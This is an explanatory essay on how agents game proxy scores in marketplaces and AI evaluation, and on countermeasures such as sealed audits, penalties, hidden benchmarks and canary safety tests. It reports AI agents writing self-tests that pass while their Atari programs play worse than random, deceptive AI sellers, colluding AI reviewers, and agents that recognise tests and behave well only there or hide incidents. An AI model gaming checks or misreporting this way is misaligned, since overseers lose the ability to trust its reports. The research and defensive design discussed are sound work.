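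Manheim also covers false evidence and filtered evidence, and a rating system is vulnerable to both. Suppose 70 of a seller's 100 customers are happy and all 100 would leave a review. If the seller persuades 20 of the unhappy customers not to post, its share of positive reviews rises from 70% to 87.5%, although every remaining review is true.

Limiting how hard an agent optimises its own score can prevent it from over-exploiting a flawed proxy, but Manheim points out that this does not protect it from exploitation by other agents. For example, a seller who avoids buying fake reviews still loses customers to sellers who buy them.

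### When competition exposes gaming

Competition can also remove gamers if customers find out how good their purchase was and can take their business elsewhere. Suppose buyers in the market with honest sellers and gamers see the true quality of every job, and payoffs are based on it. Honest sellers still earn 0.41, but gamers earn only 0.20. After six rounds, the gamers' share falls from 10% to about 0.15%.

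Buyers need to discover true quality on only some jobs. If payoffs follow true quality for a fraction q of jobs and p for the rest, a gamer earns 0.59 − 0.39q on average, which falls below 0.41 once q exceeds about 46%. A lower fraction could be enough if disappointed buyers never return, because the gamer then loses future jobs too.

Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market in which the 12 sellers and 12 buyers were all AI agents. A single deceptive party controlled some sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers discovered a car's true quality after paying and could then vote the seller up or down. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the deceptive sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

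Deceptive sellers earned little in this market. When the deceptive party controlled three of the 12 sellers, it took less than 5% of revenue. When it controlled nine, it took only 10% to 17%. The buyers couldn't recognise sellers they had dealt with before, so a real customer who remembers a bad seller might do better. Each setting had only three runs, and one AI model played all the sellers.

Honest trade still suffered because buyers passed on more cars. As the number of deceptive sellers rose from three to nine, purchase offers fell from about ten per round to six. Akerlof's theory predicts this kind of decline when buyers know that many of the goods for sale are bad.

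The market also depended on errors being found quickly. Errors in address lists can take months to surface, so a seller could use its good score to win many more jobs before then.

In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, the deceptive party also replaced any identity whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8. Starting every new seller at a low reputation would make this tactic less profitable, but it would also make it harder for honest newcomers to get their first jobs.

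## What must an external measure be like, and how should it be used?

Buyers can drive gamers out of a market only if they discover bad work soon enough. If they can't, the operator has to check some of the work. In the address-cleaning marketplace, the operator could mail letters to a sample of the cleaned addresses and count how many come back. The count is an external measure if sellers cannot record it themselves, find out which addresses are in the sample, or influence the result. An audit applies such a measure to a sample of jobs or to a proposed change.

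### Agents that write their own tests

Guo and colleagues, who derived the limit on detectors that use only visible records, also ran an experiment (July 2026) in which AI agents marked their own work. Each agent wrote a program to play an Atari video game and a set of tests for that program, and could rewrite both over ten rounds. The researchers then measured the program's true performance in 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games behaved slightly differently from the ones the agent knew. For example, the controls could stick, so the game repeated an earlier action.

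All 35 programs, one for each combination of seven AI models and five games, ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, including Seaquest, where its program scored zero in the game itself and random play averages 68.

Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7. These programs were only slightly worse than random, but they lost every point, and the agents' tests still rated them at 0.83 or higher.

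Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run of Breakout, the true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of the agent's tests. The agents could not observe the hidden conditions, so even a test written in good faith could miss what mattered.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules to make the agents' tests more reliable. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. In Breakout, both rules led to lower final scores than no rule for four of the six models tested. An agent can make its tests stricter for situations that rarely occur, and a program can beat a trivial baseline even after losing most of its earlier skill.

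### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' alternative was to run the current program and the proposed one on a hidden set of games. If their average scores are b and c, the system accepts the proposal when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

The margin on the right allows for noise. If the current program scores 20, ρ is 10% and the minimum margin δ_min is 1, a new program needs at least 18. The agent can still use its own tests to find mistakes, but the system no longer uses those tests to decide what to accept.

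The audit has four conditions, each of which closes off one way to fail:

- The system sets the test cases from outside, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The cases and scores stay confidential, so the agent cannot adapt to them.
- The agent receives one bit of feedback, accept or reject, so the audit score does not become a new target.
- The system keeps the old version if the new one is clearly worse, so a measured loss does not reach users.

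Guo and colleagues also kept the audit games separate from the games they used to measure true performance. An operator needs the same separation, because scores on the cases used to decide which changes to accept overstate how good the accepted changes are.

The table shows average final scores in Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
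|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no protection, and Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to about the human level. In three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one.

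Keeping the audit scores confidential also seems to matter. When the agents could see them after a rejection, the average fell for five of the six models, most sharply for Doubao, from 35.1 to 12.7. But Doubao's three runs with the sealed audit spanned 52 points, so the size of that drop is very uncertain. Even with the scores revealed, five of the six models did better than with no protection.

The self-test gate keeps the old version unless the new one does well enough on the agent's own tests. Like the sealed audit, it can reject a change, but its evidence comes from the agent. The comparison in the table does not control for how many programs each agent tried, so Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller pilot in which every method had the same number of attempts. Across four models, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed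 audit.

In that pilot, about four fifths of the improvement came without any external measure. Agents reached similar peaks under all three conditions, but the unprotected agents then lost 6.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with the audit. In the main comparison, however, the self-test gate averaged 9.6 across the five models with complete results, no better than the 9.8 for no protection, while the audit averaged 21.6. The audit's advantage over the self-test gate could therefore be anywhere from small to very large. The pilot compared the methods more fairly but was smaller.

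The acceptance rule compares each proposal with the current version, so small losses can add up. With a 10% margin, ten successive changes that each lose 10% would all pass, and a score of 20 would fall to about 7. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each proposal with the best version so far.

### How often to audit and how much to charge

A sealed audit of a program can simply reject a bad change. A marketplace operator usually audits work after paying for it, so it needs a penalty large enough to make gaming unprofitable. If gaming gains G per job, the operator audits a share a of jobs, and an audit catches gaming with probability d, the penalty F has to satisfy

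F > G / (a × d)

The idle seller that raised its score from 0.50 to 0.76 increased its half of the measured surplus by 0.39 per job. If the operator audits 10% of jobs and detects 80% of the gaming in those jobs, the penalty must exceed 0.39 / 0.08, or about 4.9, to deter this gaming. It must exceed about 9.8 if the operator audits 5% of jobs, and about 1 if it audits 50%.

The penalty also has to cover any charge the seller avoids by gaming. If the seller is normally charged for half the measured harm, the higher score saves it another 0.26 per job. The total gain is then 0.65, and the penalty must exceed 8.1.

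A lower penalty can be enough for a seller that could do honest work instead. In the earlier market of honest sellers and gamers, honest sellers netted 0.41 per job and gamers netted 0.59. At the same audit and catch rates, any penalty above 2.25 would make honest work pay better.

These figures hold only if sellers cannot tell which jobs the operator will audit. If a seller recognises half of the audited jobs in advance and does those properly, the effective audit rate falls to 5% and the penalty has to double. The seller must also be able to pay the penalty. A penalty of 4.9 is about 12 times what an honest seller earns from a job, so the operator needs a deposit of at least 4.9 from sellers who might otherwise disappear.

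Good work sometimes fails an audit by mistake. If 2% of audited honest jobs fail, an honest seller loses an average of about 0.01 per job, which is small compared with its earnings of 0.41. If 20% fail, it loses 0.10, or nearly a quarter of its earnings. Higher penalties therefore reduce the need for audits only if the audits are accurate.

### How many audits it takes to test a claim

Besides deterring gaming, audits show whether a score matches the true rate. Suppose a group of jobs has p = 0.76, but only 50% are beneficial. An audit of 100 of them would find about 50 beneficial jobs, and rarely more than 60. If the true rate were 76%, the audit would find about 76, and rarely fewer than 67. A cut-off of 64 gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time in either case.

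Ten audits do not reliably distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 76%. If the operator accepts the claim when at least seven of the ten jobs are beneficial, it wrongly accepts the claim about 17% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and wrongly rejects it about 20% of the time when the true rate is 76%. Smaller differences need more audits, and separating 76% from 70% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 400.

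An imperfect audit makes the calculation slightly harder. If an audit catches 80% of bad jobs and passes every good one, a true rate of 50% good jobs looks like 60%, and a true rate of 76% looks like 81%. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 21, which is still easy to detect with 100 audits. But the operator needs to know the catch rate to recover the true figure.

If the operator audits 10% of jobs, a seller has to complete about 1,000 jobs before the operator has audited 100 of them. Most sellers will never complete that many. The operator can learn about them sooner by pooling audit results from sellers that share an owner, a model or a method, though this risks blaming a careful seller for the others' work.

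### Why SWARM's audits made no difference

SWARM includes random audits that penalize any violation they detect. Aiersilan and Savitt varied the share of interactions audited from zero to 50%. Measured toxicity barely changed, from 0.2985 with no audits to 0.2998 with half the interactions audited, and welfare fell from 112 to 107.

The audits could not deter the scripted agents, because these agents cannot change their behaviour to avoid a penalty. Audits only lowered their payoffs, which explains why welfare fell. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest instead that the deterrent effect may already be at its limit at low audit rates, or that the penalties may be too weak. But measured toxicity was just as low with no audits, which rules out the first explanation, and a larger penalty would not have changed the agents' behaviour either.

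The metric is also a problem, because measured toxicity depends only on the observables and would have missed any improvement in the work that did not change them. To test audits, a simulation needs to record each interaction's true value and include agents that can respond to penalties.

In another SWARM experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt combined charges for harm with an adaptive acceptance threshold, and measured toxicity fell by 34% while welfare rose by 137%. This gives some idea of how much adaptation matters, but the experiment did not test audits, and it too measured success by the proxy.

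### Using audits to correct the score

An operator can also use audits to correct the proxy for jobs it never checks. In the hypothetical market described earlier, measured toxicity in the second month was 0.250 and actual toxicity was 0.400. A random audit would show that the proxy was 0.15 too low on average, and the operator could add that amount to its estimate for the whole market.

The audited jobs have to represent the rest. Suppose the operator flags 100 of 1,000 jobs as suspicious. It audits 50 of the flagged jobs and finds 40 bad ones, then audits 90 of the other 900 and finds nine. Of the audited jobs, 35% were bad. But the flagged group contains about 80 bad jobs and the rest about 90, so about 17% of all jobs are bad. The operator can audit suspicious jobs more often, as long as it also audits some of the others and weights each group's results by the group's size.

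Correcting individual scores is harder. In the earlier case where idle sellers' harmful jobs scored the same 0.76 as ordinary ones, audits would lead the operator to lower the label for both groups to 0.38. The average would then be right, but ordinary sellers' jobs would score far too low and idle sellers' jobs far too high. To separate the two groups, the operator has to recalibrate by seller or by a feature that differs between them, such as high engagement with no task progress.

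Every recalibration also reveals something about the audits. If jobs with high engagement suddenly score lower, sellers can infer what the auditors found and start to inflate something else, so the operator has to keep auditing after each change.

### Spending a few evaluations where they matter

Full evaluations can be too expensive to run on every option. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a rule for choosing which options to evaluate. The first step is to compare the proxy with full evaluations on a separate set of past cases, to learn how far off it tends to be. Each new evaluation then goes to the option where it is most likely to improve the decision for its cost.

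An operator might choose between three new ways of assigning jobs. Option A would gain 10. Option B would gain either 14 or 4, with equal chances, and option C either 5 or −1. Without further evidence, the operator should choose A. Evaluating B would lead the operator to switch half the time and gain 4 more in those cases, so the evaluation is worth 2 on average. Evaluating C is worth nothing, because even the better result would not change the choice.

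Wang and colleagues measure success by regret, the true gain of the best option minus that of the option chosen. In their main driving test, they had eight candidate changes and could evaluate four. Average regret was 0.0055 under their rule, 87% lower than the 0.0435 from spreading the evaluations evenly.

Results elsewhere were mixed. In Leduc, a simplified poker game, where the two methods differed only in which candidates they evaluated, regret fell from 0.046 to 0.009. In another simple card game, it barely changed. In a set of multi-agent games, the main result was too noisy to interpret, and in one secondary test the rule did significantly worse than spreading the evaluations evenly. Two earlier driving tests were also inconclusive at their main budgets. Wang and colleagues, whose tests were all simulations, conclude that the rule helps when the proxy's errors are large enough to change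 the decision and the evaluations are precise enough to reveal them.

A marketplace operator that uses this rule still needs some random audits, because a seller whose jobs could not affect any decision would otherwise never be evaluated and could game its score freely.

### The audit is also a proxy

An external measure can be wrong even if no agent can influence it. Guo and colleagues' sealed audit accepted one change in Breakout that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later proposals, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0. These rejections prevented further losses but kept in place a program that was worse than the one it had replaced.

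Such errors come partly from chance, because an audit uses a limited number of cases. Adding cases reduces this error, but not the error caused by differences between the audit and real use. An audit that posts letters only to city addresses will not detect a seller who neglects rural ones, however many letters it sends.

The decision itself can also change real conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that a car changing lanes affects how the cars around it move, so a test in which the other cars ignore it can favour the wrong manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues also looked at changes in the poker game Leduc that the proxy rated as improvements. Of these changes, 2.5% turned out to be harmful when the opponent had one step to adapt, and 51.7% when it had eight. A marketplace operator that tests a new fee on a few sellers for a week may likewise get a good result that disappears once every seller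 has had time to adjust.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, argues that a better test score alone does not establish that a new version of an agent will do better in deployment. The comparison should run both versions on the same fresh cases and require a lead large enough to allow for differences between the test and real use. For example, if the comparison could overstate the benefit of a change by up to 3 points, a measured gain of 2 points does not justify the change.

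### Reuse leaks information

Fresh cases matter because picking the change with the best audit score tends to overstate its quality. Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes that all succeed on 50% of jobs, and the operator audits each on 100 jobs. By chance alone, the highest score will be about 59%. If the operator adopts that change and reports its audit score, the reported success rate will be about 9 percentage points too high, even though the agent never saw the audit. A second audit on new jobs would bring the estimate back to about 50%.

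Agents can also learn from the audit's repeated answers. One accept-or-reject decision reveals little, but ten can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. An agent with unlimited submissions could change one feature at a time and work out what the audit rewards. Limiting submissions and regularly replacing the test cases slow this down.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies this problem for AI benchmarks, where an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden set, the developer prepares for every task that might be in it. An evaluator with four kinds of task can therefore encourage work on ten, provided the developer believes that any of the ten could be in the hidden set.

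A score based on a single task is very noisy. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round, the variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, but the developer sees more of the hidden set. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society after t rounds is at most a fixed maximum multiplied by

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, ten rounds of four tasks each give 9% of the maximum. Ten rounds of 32 tasks give 44%, in exchange for scores with a little over a third of the random error.

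An evaluator can recover by finding what its tests neglect and adding it, for instance by following up on users' complaints. In a simulation based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the loss kept growing when the evaluator left its mix of tasks unchanged. When it corrected part of the mix each round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. Revealing many tasks and updating them slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say it is the default for many benchmarks.

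The argument doesn't cover cheating on a hidden test, because developers in this model can neglect tasks but cannot fake success on them. And if a developer correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only four kinds of task, secrecy no longer gives it a reason to work on the other six. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the test for mistakes or bias.

### When private tests make scores less accurate

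A private test may also measure something slightly different from the public one it replaces. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and 13 benchmarks. Language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and investors. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues compared the published score with how well the models served the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely.

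When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten and widened on three: clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs of the simulation.

The private versions weighted the abilities they tested slightly differently. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the developers were stronger. For example, a model with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning scores 0.605 if knowledge counts for 65%, and 0.65 if the two count equally. The score rises even though the model is the same and its customers are no more satisfied.

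The changed weights explain this result more than secrecy does. When Dave and colleagues made the tests private but kept the weights the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. In a version of the simulation where fixed rules replaced the language models, the new weights alone accounted for more than 90% of the change in the gaps, and the developers' abilities barely changed on most benchmarks. The simulation therefore gives little evidence on whether private tests discourage gaming, even for the ten benchmarks that improved. It does give an operator a reason to check that a hidden test covers the same mix of work as customers' paid jobs.

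### Judging work when nobody knows the right answer

Some work produces no external result that shows whether it was done well. Two competent people may disagree about whether a marketing plan is good, and nobody can rerun the year with a different plan to find out. Peer prediction tries to get honest judgements in such cases by paying each reviewer according to how their report relates to the other reviewers' reports.

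The simplest version pays two reviewers when they agree, but they can earn the full amount by calling every job good. A common correction takes the rate at which they agree on the same job and subtracts the rate at which their reports match on different jobs. Reviewers who always answer "good" have a rate of 100% for both, so they earn nothing. If half the jobs are good and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of shared jobs and match on 50% of different ones, so they earn 0.18.

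The reviewers can score higher by agreeing to judge jobs by something superficial. Suppose half of all jobs come with a confident summary and both reviewers approve only those jobs. Their verdicts always match on the same job and match half the time on different jobs, so they score 0.50, nearly three times their score for honest judgement. AI reviewers built on the same model might do this without coordinating, because they tend to notice the same things.

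Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether several such methods gave higher rewards to students who graded their classmates' work more accurately. They used a simulation and real peer grades from four semesters. Most of the methods did poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that did best were very easy to exploit by reporting strategically. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods better at rewarding accuracy and harder to exploit.

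A reward that is fair on average can still be unfair to individuals. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. A marketplace that freezes accounts based on peer prediction would face the same objection. Peer prediction can help combine opinions, but it is not an external measure when the reviewers are also sellers in the market, because the evidence then comes from the sellers.

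### Hidden test cases

Sometimes the operator can create a job for which it knows the right answer. For example, it can add 50 errors to a clean address list and submit the list as an ordinary job. The number of errors the seller corrects directly measures its work, at least on errors of that kind.

*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes hidden tests for scoring AI agents in marketplaces. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and is not a standard. The tests check whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so they measure safety rather than the quality of ordinary work. They account for up to 100 of the 1,000 points in an agent's score.

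The draft addresses several of the problems described above. It calls for at least 50 test prompts. Each month the marketplace would retire the most-used tenth and add 10 to 15 new ones. The AI models that judge unclear answers would stay secret and change every quarter. An operator's agents would count together towards the activity threshold for testing, so the operator could not avoid the tests by spreading its work over many identities.

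An agent needs only ten tests in 90 days to receive a safety score. If the tests carry equal weight, an agent that refuses only half of all harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing at least eight out of ten, enough to reach the safety score of 80 that the draft's top tier requires. The draft's worked example also mistakenly gives an agent 75 points, which is below that threshold, when the formula gives 89.

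At least three AI models vote on each unclear answer. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Lu proves that repeating an independent check can make errors as rare as desired, provided each check is right at least two thirds of the time. Lu also notes that this result does not cover judges whose errors are correlated.

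The tests would run in separate sessions, so that harmful requests never reach a paying customer's job. But separate sessions give agents a chance to tell tests from real work. The draft proposes putting three to five realistic messages before each test to try to prevent this. An agent that never refuses harmful requests in real work would still score about 70 if it recognised 70% of the tests and behaved well in those.

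The draft treats the link between test results and real behaviour as an assumption still to be checked. After 90 days, the marketplace would compare agents' safety scores with their records of real incidents. If the scores explained less than 30% of the variation in incidents, the marketplace would have to review the whole set of tests. The incident records also need protection from the agents, since an agent that hides its incidents would make the tests look more accurate than they are.
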